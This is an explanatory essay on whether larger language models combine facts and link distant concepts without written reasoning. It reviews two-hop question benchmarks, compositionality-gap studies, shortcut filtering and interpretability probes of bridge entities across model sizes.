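# Do larger language models link more distant concepts without written reasoning?

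## The claim and three meanings of distance between concepts

A large language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually measure its size by the number of parameters. Open models range from about a hundred million parameters to more than a trillion. Larger models store more facts and score better on most tests. Some people believe they also have longer associative reach, meaning that when they answer without written reasoning, they link more distant concepts, such as social instability and defense spending.

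The claim is hard to test because "further apart" can mean at least three things, and because a model can link two concepts in ways that don't depend on an ability to connect distant ones. Nobody appears to have published a direct test on pairs of broad concepts across several sizes of one model family, so the evidence has to come from experiments on somewhat different questions.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

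The program first splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. Each layer updates them, partly using information from earlier tokens. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

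Most of training is this same next-token prediction on an enormous amount of text. Each time, the parameters shift slightly toward values that would have made the actual next token more probable. Developers then adjust the model with example conversations, human ratings and other methods in a stage called post-training.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer. This is chain-of-thought (CoT), which the blog post *What is reasoning* describes as ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad. Every later forward pass can read that text. Without a scratchpad, the model has to combine the relevant information inside the network before it answers, which researchers call latent reasoning. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence.

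The question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Billie Jean'?" requires two hops, where a hop is one fact or relation the model must apply to reach the answer. The first hop goes from the song to Michael Jackson, and the second goes from him to Katherine Jackson. Michael Jackson, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. A model has only one hop left once it has written his name, but if it answers immediately, it must do both hops internally or use a shortcut, such as a memorized association between the song and the mother.

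### What OpenAI said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI published the clearest form of the claim when it released its GPT-4.5 model in February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the model's improved ability to "draw connections, and generate creative insights without reasoning" to more unsupervised learning, which here means next-token prediction with more data and computing power. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), says that scaling this kind of learning "improves associative thinking".

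The release page instead reports that GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 38.2% for the earlier GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the category. The system card reports that accuracy on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, rose from 28% to 78%. But SimpleQA and PersonQA mostly measure factual recall, and testers could have preferred GPT-4.5's answers for their tone as easily as for their insight.

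The release page also lists harder benchmarks. On the AIME '24 mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Those problems take several steps, but OpenAI uses "without reasoning" to mean without a separate thinking phase before the response. A model can still work through a problem in its visible answer, so such scores cannot show what it links without written reasoning.

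OpenAI's release page for GPT-4.5 reported no test that asked it and a smaller model to connect remote concepts. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but gave no parameter count. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter analysis, guessed that the model had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, roughly five times as many as GPT-4, and roughly twice the data, but warned that no released numbers supported the guess. It also described polls by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which most people preferred the writing of the smaller GPT-4o.

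### Three meanings of distance

Distance can mean dissimilarity of meaning. An embedding represents a word or phrase as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it appears. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Semantic distance, which word-association tests rely on, is usually one minus the cosine similarity. "Social instability" is probably closer to "defense spending" than to "photosynthesis", because the first two both belong to the vocabulary of politics, but it is probably closer still to "unrest". The exact distances depend on which embeddings you use.

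Distance can also mean the number of inferential steps between two concepts. A plausible chain for the example has three links: unrest makes a government likelier to fall, a government that fears falling leans on its armed forces, and armed forces that a government leans on tend to get more money. Nigeria roughly fits this pattern. Vision of Humanity's *Rising military spending in a fragmenting world* attributes a sharp rise in the country's military budget to escalating insurgencies, and Dawn's *Pakistan’s defence spending rises 11pc as worldwide expenditure hits $2.89 trillion* (2026) puts the increase at 55%. No link is certain. For example, a government that fears falling might spend on police or bread subsidies instead.

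The count of three is somewhat arbitrary. Another person could split the middle link in two, or replace the whole chain with the single statement "unrest raises military spending". The number of steps between two concepts depends on which statements the reasoner has already learned, and these differ between models trained on different text.

The last meaning is rarity of co-occurrence, or how seldom two items appear in the same training document or sequence. Raw counts are misleading, since a pair may be rare only because one of its items is rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, corrects for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would if they were independent. The study applies PMI to image captions, but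 the measure works for any text.

By this measure the two subjects in the example are close, because economists have studied them together for decades. Blomberg (1992), in *Growth, Political Instability, and the Defense Burden*, built a model in which corrupt rulers use defense as imperfect insurance against overthrow. The abstract describes this in one sentence, which covers most of the three-link chain. Olejnik (2024), in *Left-Wing Butter vs. Right-Wing Guns*, refers to "dozens of works" that tie military expenditure to external threats, internal threats such as separatism and terrorism, and the state of the economy. Goel and Nelson (2026), in *Does Military Spending Stabilize or Destabilize Governments?*, cover more than 150 countries. The cross-border version has also been studied. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports a study by Ruixing Cao which found that between 2000 and 2015 the United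 States tended to spend more on defense abroad in countries facing domestic terrorism.

Some of this is too recent to be in GPT-4.5's training data, which Interconnects dates to 2023 at the latest. Blomberg's paper and most of the literature that Olejnik reviews are old enough to be in it. Outsiders cannot check whether they are, but a model trained on even a little of this literature could link social instability with defense spending from memory, in one step.

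So the pair is moderately far apart in meaning and about three steps apart if one builds the chain from scratch, but the two appear close together in text. Will Smith and his mother, Caroline Bright, are only one hop apart, yet her name appears just 48 times in the Pile, a large public training corpus. An experiment that varies one kind of distance may therefore provide little evidence about the others. This is also why some two-hop experiments discard questions whose first and last items appear in the same document.

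### A simple measure of association

To put a number on a link, one can ask how much naming concept A raises the probability that the model continues with concept B:

association(A → B) = log P(B | prompt naming A) − log P(B | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt has the same form but leaves A out. A score of zero means that naming A did not change the probability of B. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a score of one nat means that naming A made B about 2.7 times as probable. In an invented example, a model gives "defense spending" a probability of 0.5% after "The government will probably raise", and 2% when "Social instability is growing" comes before those words. The score is log 4, or about 1.4 nats.

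*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives the human equivalent. In a set of word-association norms, 94% of people who saw SHOVE answered PUSH, while PUSH made up only 0.05% of answers across all cue words. The association is log(0.94 / 0.0005), or 7.54 nats, so the cue made the answer about 1,900 times as likely.

For multiple-choice questions, the subtraction dates back at least to 2020, when Brown and colleagues used a version of it to score OpenAI's GPT-3 model on three datasets, with the string "A:" as the neutral prompt. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested it much more widely and fitted the neutral prompt to each task. They were addressing the problem that different wordings of one idea compete for probability. A model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which leaves little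 for the listed option, "whirlpool bath". Dividing by the option's probability after a neutral prompt corrects for the rarity of the wording. They also found that a model's estimate of a phrase with no context varied wildly, so they used a short stem from the same kind of sentence, such as "because" for "The bar closed because". The correction doesn't fully remove the competition between wordings. If a prompt about instability pushes a model toward "military budget", the score for "defense spending" will understate the link, so a careful test would add up the probabilities of several phrasings.

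Their results include an early hint about the effect of model size. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an everyday event, accuracy under this scoring rose from 74.4% for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to 89.2% for the 175-billion-parameter one, without written reasoning. But the links COPA tests are short and familiar, and nobody screened them for co-occurrence.

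The score cannot confirm an inference. "Salt" raises the probability of "pepper", although no argument leads from one to the other. In the defense example, the economists disagree. In *Growth, Political Instability and the Defence Burden*, the later version of Blomberg's work, higher defense spending is associated with less political instability. Goel and Nelson find that military spending increases fragility, although the effect loses statistical significance over some of the shorter periods. Both findings also run from spending to stability, whereas the three-link chain runs from stability to spending. A model could absorb any of these findings, or a confused mixture of them, and get the same high score.

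This difference is also hard to compare between models. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, computed essentially the same quantity for whole prompts and responses. On a public instruction dataset called Tulu 3, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 78.2, and a version of the same size with further training on Tulu 3 data averaged 112.4. An 8-billion-parameter model with Tulu 3 training averaged only 97.3, although it gave the responses a higher probability than the small retrained model did, both with the prompt and without it. The small model's average was higher only because its probabilities without the prompt were so low. Comparisons of model size should therefore examine both terms and not just the difference. Oyama and colleagues also caution that a strong association does not make a response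 appropriate.

Models also tend to favor tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues studied this tendency in *Better and Worse with Scale*, using two model families that ranged from 14 million to 13 billion parameters. It changed systematically with size, growing for some kinds of context and shrinking for others. If A and B share a word, as "social instability" and "social spending" do, part of any size trend could come from this tendency. A neutral prompt that names an unrelated concept is a better control than one that names no concept.

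Researchers can compute the score exactly only if they can see token probabilities. With a closed model, they may have to ask it to state the probabilities in words. Woodrow and Piech found that the score's second term, the base rate, was the main obstacle on two of their three datasets.

### Rival explanations

If a larger model linked more distant pairs of concepts than a smaller one, a greater ability to connect distant concepts would explain the result. So would the concepts appearing together in the training text, better recall of single facts, prompting and extra computation, or differences in data and post-training between the models.

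Co-occurrence is a serious rival because larger models may need less of it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two ends of a fact, such as France and Paris, appeared in the same stretch of training text. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could approximate how the model gets from one to the other. The formula worked consistently once the pairs in a relation co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B (1 billion). Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the formula doesn't have to work for a model to answer correctly. OLMo-7B matched stars to their constellations 84% of the time, although those pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Still, if the pattern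 holds, a larger model would link rarer pairs than a small one simply because it learns more from each co-occurrence.

Other work supports this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the log frequency of a fact in the training text and the probability of recalling it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites evidence that some neurons respond to particular word sequences, and that larger models have more of them. But *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that co-occurrence explained less and less of the improvement in word prediction as training went on, so co-occurrence is unlikely to be the full explanation even in small models.

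Better recall is the rival explanation that is easiest to underrate, because its effects can look like an ability to link more distant concepts. Suppose a chain needs three facts, and the model recalls each independently with probability 0.8 and always combines the facts it recalls. The chain succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or 51%. If recall rises to 0.95, the chain succeeds 86% of the time, even though the model is no better at combining facts.

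| Facts in the chain | Success at 0.80 recall per fact | Success at 0.95 recall per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The gap is 15 points for a single fact and 49 for a chain of ten. If reach is defined as the longest chain that succeeds at least half the time, it goes from 3 facts to 13. Real facts are not independent, since a model that knows one thing about Nigerian politics probably knows others, and that would shrink the effect. But recall does grow with size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models on questions of graded obscurity and found that accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.910). Release date made no detectable difference. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues against the view that larger models just "know more", which it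 calls the default assumption about scale.

The remedy is to count only multi-hop questions for which the model correctly answers a separate question about each fact. Latent composability is the share of these multi-hop questions that the model also answers correctly without CoT. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that the model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. If larger models do better only because they recall more facts, latent composability should stay flat as model size increases.

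Extra computation can also be mistaken for reach. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 14.6% of the questions in FRAMES, a set that mostly requires several facts at once, when it wrote no reasoning tokens, and 64.9% when it wrote an average of 675. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 50.4% to 52.8%. Filler tokens, such as a count to 300 before the answer, contain no reasoning but still give the network more positions in which to compute. Oyama and colleagues found that repeating the prompt systematically shifts a model's probabilities. A comparison of model sizes has to hold reasoning tokens, filler tokens and prompt repetition constant.

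The same FRAMES results show how post-training can distort a comparison. Without reasoning tokens, the cheaper GPT-5-mini scored 22.0%, well above GPT-5. It also gave wrong answers to 61.9% of the questions, against 10.4% for GPT-5. If those percentages share a base, GPT-5 did not answer about three-quarters of the questions and GPT-5-mini about a sixth. The stronger model may well have been able to link more distant concepts but scored lower because it did not guess. Li likewise warns that refusals can lower a model's measured knowledge by tens of percentage points.

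GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o differ in nearly all of these respects. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had more data and computing power, changes to architecture and optimization, new supervision techniques, and training data derived from smaller models. If GPT-4.5 is better at drawing connections, comparing it with GPT-4o cannot show that its size is the reason. Experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of size use models from one family, with the same training text and prompts, and vary only the number of parameters.

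## Two-hop factual questions put to small and large models

Two-hop factual questions are the usual way to test whether a model can combine facts without written reasoning. Each question has one right answer, and researchers can ask about the two facts separately to check that the model knows them. These questions test the claim about size only indirectly, because they rely on recorded facts, such as who a singer's mother is, while the claim concerns looser links that are open to argument, such as the one between social instability and defense spending. Still, if larger models can link more distant concepts, they should combine two known facts more often than smaller models do.

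### The gap that did not shrink

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions, along with the two single-hop questions behind each one. The paper introduced the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model that knows both facts fails to combine them. When the model writes no reasoning, the gap is 100% minus latent composability.

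Many of the questions came from a set called Compositional Celebrities. A typical one asks for an attribute of the country where a celebrity was born, such as its international calling code. For the painter Frida Kahlo, the model has to connect Kahlo to Mexico and Mexico to its calling code, 52. Both facts are common in text, but people rarely have a reason to write them together. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) reused 6,547 of these questions, covering 14 types, with 117 countries as possible intermediate answers.

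Larger GPT-3 models did better on single-hop questions and on two-hop questions. But single-hop accuracy rose faster, so the gap did not shrink.

The gap depends on the ratio of two-hop questions answered to pairs of facts recalled. In the invented example below, the large model recalls three times as many pairs of facts as the small one and answers three times as many two-hop questions, so the gap is the same for both.

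| Out of 100 two-hop questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 20 | 60 |
| Model also answers the two-hop question | 8 | 24 |
| Compositionality gap | 60% | 60% |
| Gap on the 20 questions whose facts both models know | 60% | 40% |

The large model answers many more two-hop questions than the small one. The flat gap suggests that all of this improvement comes from knowing more facts, as the recall explanation holds, though a user might well take it as a sign that the large model links more distant concepts.

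The last row shows why that conclusion can be wrong too. The large model combines 12 of the 20 pairs that both models know, so it is better than the small model at combining them. But it also knows 40 further pairs, which are probably more obscure, and combines only 12 of those. These harder questions lower its average to the small model's level. The gap can therefore stay flat even when the large model is better at combining facts, so Press and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears.

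Some later work is consistent with the gap staying flat as models grow. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) probed the internal states of Llama 2 models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* and found that the first hop grew stronger with model size but the second did not. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also reports that models trained on controlled facts showed a gap at every size tested.

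### Newer open models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, got a different result with newer models. They used 18 two-step tasks. Some were factual, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year. Others asked the model to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, or to add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt showed only the inputs and outputs of ten solved examples, and the model had to infer from these what to do with the next input.

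The Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose separate steps it could do, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples for which the model could do every step had no correlation with the share for which it could also do the combination (r² = 0.00).

The size comparison used four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each. For Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. For OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap did not narrow at all between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter one.

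Llama 3's latent composability rose from 28% to 61% as model size increased. This is evidence for the claim, and a 33-point rise is too large to attribute to sampling error. The leveling off among the largest models is less certain. With at most 400 examples per model, a gain of a few points would be easy to miss, and the largest model was also instruction-tuned, so size was not the only difference.

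How strongly the improvement supports greater reach depends on the tasks, and only two of the four require facts about the world. In one, the model is given a national park and has to name the capital of its country. In the other, it is given a book and has to give the author's birth year. The remaining two tasks involve Spanish opposites and arithmetic. The prompt format may also favor larger models for a reason that has little to do with reach. A model that cannot tell from ten examples that it should name the capital will fail, even if it knows both the country and the capital. The combined task is probably harder to infer from examples than either step alone, so the single-hop tests only partly control for this.

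Each model's gap also covers only the examples whose steps that model could do, so the gaps for the largest and smallest models were measured on different questions. This could hide part of an improvement, as in the invented example, or exaggerate one if the extra examples included for a larger model came from the easier tasks.

Another problem, which also affects Press and colleagues' test, is that one correct answer doesn't show that a model can reliably recall a fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a model may answer a separate question correctly and then fail to produce the same fact when a longer question depends on it. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but retrieves each fact only 80% of the time, with every attempt independent. Even when it got both single-hop answers right, it will miss 36% of the two-hop questions, because it has to retrieve both facts again. With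 95% retrieval, it will miss about 10%. So if larger models recall facts more reliably, the gap can shrink with size even though the ability to combine facts stays the same. For the same reason, latent composability doesn't fully rule out recall as an explanation.

Unreliable recall could explain the smallest Llama 3 model's whole 72% gap only if that model failed on nearly half of its second attempts at things it had just got right. That rate seems too high, though a lower one could explain some of the gap and some of its decline. *Composition Collapse* deals with the problem by counting a failure to combine facts only if the model has passed a check on each fact and then on sub-questions that match the steps of the chain. Allowing CoT corrected 70% to 75% of the remaining failures, so in most of those cases the model could produce the facts but could not combine them when it had to answer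 immediately.

### Filtering out shortcuts

Khandelwal and Pavlick did not screen their questions for shortcuts, and some look easy to answer without the middle step. One goes from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States to Washington, D.C. The park is in Washington state, so "Washington" must appear near its name very often. Another goes from the Toyota Alphard, a minivan, to the company Toyota to the city where it has its headquarters, which is also called Toyota. A model could get that one right by copying a word from the question.

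In a November 2024 study, Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed a test called SOCRATES to remove such shortcuts. They illustrate the problem with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actor Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to link Johansson to 1984, and then 1984 to the United States, since Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so many documents contain both her name and "United States". A model that has merely learned to associate the two can answer correctly without using 1984.

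A model could also answer correctly by guessing. The United States has hosted the Summer Games four times, more than any other country, so a model that ignored the name and always answered "United States" would be right about everyone born in 1904, 1932, 1984 or 1996.

The researchers searched 4.8 billion documents and excluded any question whose first and last items appeared in the same document. They also removed cases that a model could guess. They then tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 cases.

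Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, so the filter uses 4.8 billion documents as a proxy. Some pairs that passed the filter have probably appeared together in text that the search didn't cover. A missed pair can only make a model look better at combining facts, so low scores on SOCRATES are more trustworthy than high ones. The filter also removes questions that a model might have answered by combining facts even though a shortcut was available.

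The filter addresses one of the three meanings of distance, rarity of co-occurrence. A question that passes it requires a link that probably isn't stated directly anywhere in the model's training data. Filtered questions therefore test the claim about distant concepts more closely than unfiltered two-hop questions do, although the items are still people, places and dates.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a latent composability of only 8.4%, and GPT-4o had 7.6%. Even when GPT-4o knew both facts, it failed to combine them more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but it succeeded 92.8% of the time when it could write its reasoning out. Written reasoning also requires the model to recall both facts again, so unreliable recall cannot explain much of GPT-4o's failure. However, recalling a fact may be easier when the model writes it in a sentence of its own than when it is processing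 a question that depends on that fact.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested GPT-4o and found a gap of 49%. That corresponds to a latent composability of 51%, nearly seven times its score on SOCRATES. The absence of a filter cannot explain all of this difference, because the two tests also differ in many other ways, including the arithmetic, the translation and the ten solved examples. Still, readers can learn little about a model from a percentage on one of these tests without knowing which questions the model answered.

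The SOCRATES study estimates the effect of shortcuts more directly. Without the filtering, scores were about three times as high. Even this estimate may overstate the effect, because pairs that appear together in text tend to involve famous people and places, and facts about those may be easier for models to combine as well as to memorize.

The study also found that 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities were open to shortcuts. For example, the capital of the country where Kahlo was born is Mexico City, which any biography of her will mention because she was born, lived for most of her life and died there.

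This makes the flat gap in GPT-3 more surprising. Merullo and colleagues' counts suggest that larger models need fewer co-occurrences to learn a pair. If so, shortcuts should have helped the larger GPT-3 models most, which alone should have narrowed the gap. Most of the shortcuts may have been too weak for models of that generation to use. Shortcuts are a bigger problem for the shrinking gap that Khandelwal and Pavlick found, because better memorization of pairs could produce part of it. Nobody appears to have rerun their comparison with the shortcuts removed.

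### Countries and years

The overall SOCRATES scores cover types of question with very different results. The best models combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson example.

Year questions make up most of the test, and so they set the average. Suppose for simplicity that the test contained only these two types, and that a model scored exactly 80% on one and 6% on the other. An overall score of about 8% would then mean that only around 3 questions in 100 had a country in the middle:

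0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 6% ≈ 8%

If a country had linked the two facts in a quarter of the questions, the same model would have scored about 25%. With half of the questions, it would have scored 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.4% is therefore mostly a score for questions about years, not the general rate at which it could combine two facts.

By the same rough estimate, there are at most a couple of hundred country questions, which is still enough to distinguish 80% from 6%.

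The filter probably contributed to this mix. A celebrity's name often appears in the same document as the capital or currency of their home country, so many country questions would fail the check. More of the year questions would pass, because a person's name rarely appears with the host of an event from their birth year.

It is less clear why years are so much harder. One possibility is that a name is often a good clue to a country. A model can guess that someone called Takahashi is probably Japanese without recalling a biography, but it cannot guess from the name that the person was born in 1956. Another possibility is that models constantly use the country of a person or place when predicting text, for instance to choose the right language, cities and institutions. They need the birth year much less often, mostly when they have to write the year itself.

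Both types of question take two hops and passed the same co-occurrence filter, so by either measure the distances are about equal. Yet the success rates differ by a factor of more than ten, which suggests that the kind of item in the middle matters more than the number of steps. It is unknown whether the middle steps between broad concepts, such as a government that fears being overthrown, behave more like countries or more like years. If they behave like countries, a model could link quite remote concepts and still fail nearly every question about the year someone was born.

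### Larger and smaller models on SOCRATES

Within model families, the larger model did better. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. OpenAI and Google have not published parameter counts for these models, but GPT-4o mini and Flash were the cheaper versions and almost certainly smaller.

A lead of 6.7 points is large next to GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6%. If about 3% of the questions behind the comparison went through a country, going from 0% to 100% on them would add only about 3 points. More than half of the lead would then have to come from the questions about years, which even the best models nearly always failed. The 2.4-point gap between the Gemini models could come from either type of question.

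A larger model can look worse at combining facts because it recalls more of the obscure ones, so comparisons should use only the questions whose facts both models recall. In the invented example, the large model combined 12 of the 40 pairs that only it recalled. If it had combined only 6, its overall gap would have been 70%, worse than the small model's 60%, even though it did much better on the 20 pairs that both models recalled.

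The facts both models know tend to be famous, because the smaller model knows mostly famous ones. A comparison limited to these facts cannot show how the larger model handles obscure ones, where any advantage in linking distant concepts may be largest or may disappear.

Even on shared facts, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, for the same reasons as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The larger model leads in both pairs, as the claim predicts, and the test excludes the most obvious shortcuts, so the leads are better evidence than their small size suggests. But there are only two pairs of models, and one of the leads is slight.

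In a separate analysis in the SOCRATES study, the researchers kept model size constant by testing checkpoints of OLMo 7B, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Latent two-hop reasoning emerged as pretraining went on. This result is based on a small number of questions, so the exact course of the improvement is uncertain, and a single model cannot establish a general pattern.

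OLMo's training text is public, so anyone can check whether a seemingly new link appeared in it. In this result, a model became better at combining facts without gaining parameters, so more training can produce the same kind of improvement that people attribute to more parameters. Developers often train their larger models on more text, or for longer, so a difference between a large and a small model may partly come from training.

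Newer models have superseded all of the commercial ones in these comparisons. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025 (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026, and OpenAI will end developers' access to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. The low overall scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with the help of filler tokens, answered 60% of the two-hop questions on a different test.

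## What happens inside the model between question and answer

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly by combining the two facts or by using a shortcut, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. With open models, they can look in the hidden states for the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts, and alter those states to test whether the answer depends on it. Larger models might just recall the bridge entity more reliably, as the recall explanation holds, or they might use it better once they have recalled it, which would support the claim about size.

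### Reading the bridge entity in Llama 2

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to measure recall and use separately. They tested Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their 45,595 prompts covered 52 types of question. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

The entity recall score measures the first hop. The researchers take the hidden state at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", at some layer in the middle of the network. Normally only the final layer's hidden state goes to the output step, which produces the next-token probabilities. Here the researchers send the earlier hidden state there directly, a technique called the logit lens, and note the log probability of "Stevie", the first token of the bridge entity's name:

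entity recall at layer l = log P("Stevie" | hidden state at layer l)

The researchers compare the score for "Stevie" with its score on a prompt that describes someone else, because the name might be fairly probable in any text about music. To make the second prompt, they change either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The first hop counts as a success if the original prompt gives "Stevie" the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

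For the second hop, they compare the model's output after the two-hop prompt with its output after the plain prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of next-token probabilities, then

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one set of predictions gives little probability to tokens that the other favors. A higher consistency score therefore means more similar predictions. The score doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. If a model wrongly gives Mary as the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, repeating that error on the two-hop prompt would still raise its consistency score.

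The researchers then nudge the hidden state in the direction that raises entity recall fastest. If the model uses its recall of Stevie Wonder to complete the prompt, the nudge should also raise consistency. They count the second hop as a success when consistency rises. Chance is again 50%, which they confirmed with a randomly initialized model.

| Success rate at the best layer | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
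|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song (or other starting item) changed | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Evidence for the first hop grew clearly with model size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but evidence for the second hop did not. The number of question types on which the second hop succeeded more than 80% of the time fell from 10 to 7 to 5 as the models got larger.

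Both hops would succeed 25% of the time by chance. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they both succeeded for up to 46% of prompts when the starting item changed and 38% when the relation changed. The first rate did not rise with model size, but the second reached 43% in the largest model. These rates are well above chance, but they don't show that one hop leads to the other. If the two hops succeeded independently, the 7-billion-parameter model would get both right about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% and 0.63 × 0.64 = 40% of the time, respectively, close to the measured rates. The comparison is rough because the best layers for the two hops differ. By the same arithmetic, better recall alone could account for the rise to 43%.

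The averages combine very different results for different types of question. When the model had to go from a national anthem to a country and then to its president, the second hop succeeded more than 80% of the time at every model size. That fits the results on SOCRATES, the test from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), where the best models did far better when the intermediate answer was a country than when it was a year.

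The flat second-hop result is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because the test records only whether consistency went up, not by how much. An intervention that barely changes the output counts the same as one that changes the answer. The largest model could therefore rely on the bridge entity much more heavily than the smallest and still get the same percentage. The researchers also altered one layer at a time, but they expect the real process to be spread over several layers and tokens, so their figures may be a lower bound.

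The first-hop figures also have a problem. The 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model comes from the last layer. The network does no further computation with a mid-prompt token's hidden state after that layer, so recall there cannot help the model find the mother.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the compositionality gap may have stayed flat across GPT-3 sizes because the second hop did not improve with scale. The gap did narrow with size in the newer Llama 3 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, so either the second-hop result is specific to older models or the method used to measure the second hop missed an improvement.

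### When the bridge comes too late

A model can recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono, and still fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that the problem is timing. A forward pass goes through each layer once. Suppose only layers 5 to 15 can look up Lennon's wife. If the model identifies Lennon as the performer only at layer 20, those layers have already run.

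The researchers tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the chain missing, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Ono". To read the hidden states, they used Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe them. They copied a hidden state into the placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model continued from the placeholder with "John Lennon", they concluded that the hidden state encoded Lennon.

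When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity (the one in Lennon's role) was readable at the end of the phrase describing it in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. It usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5.

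The researchers then reran each failed question and copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could process it with its early layers. This back-patching could produce the right answer to between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, which shows that the model contained the knowledge needed for those questions. But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which pair to pick, and Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't yet practical.

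The direct evidence that models fail because the bridge appears too late is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones, by 0.2 to 3 layers. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching would also help if a model needed more processing for some other reason.

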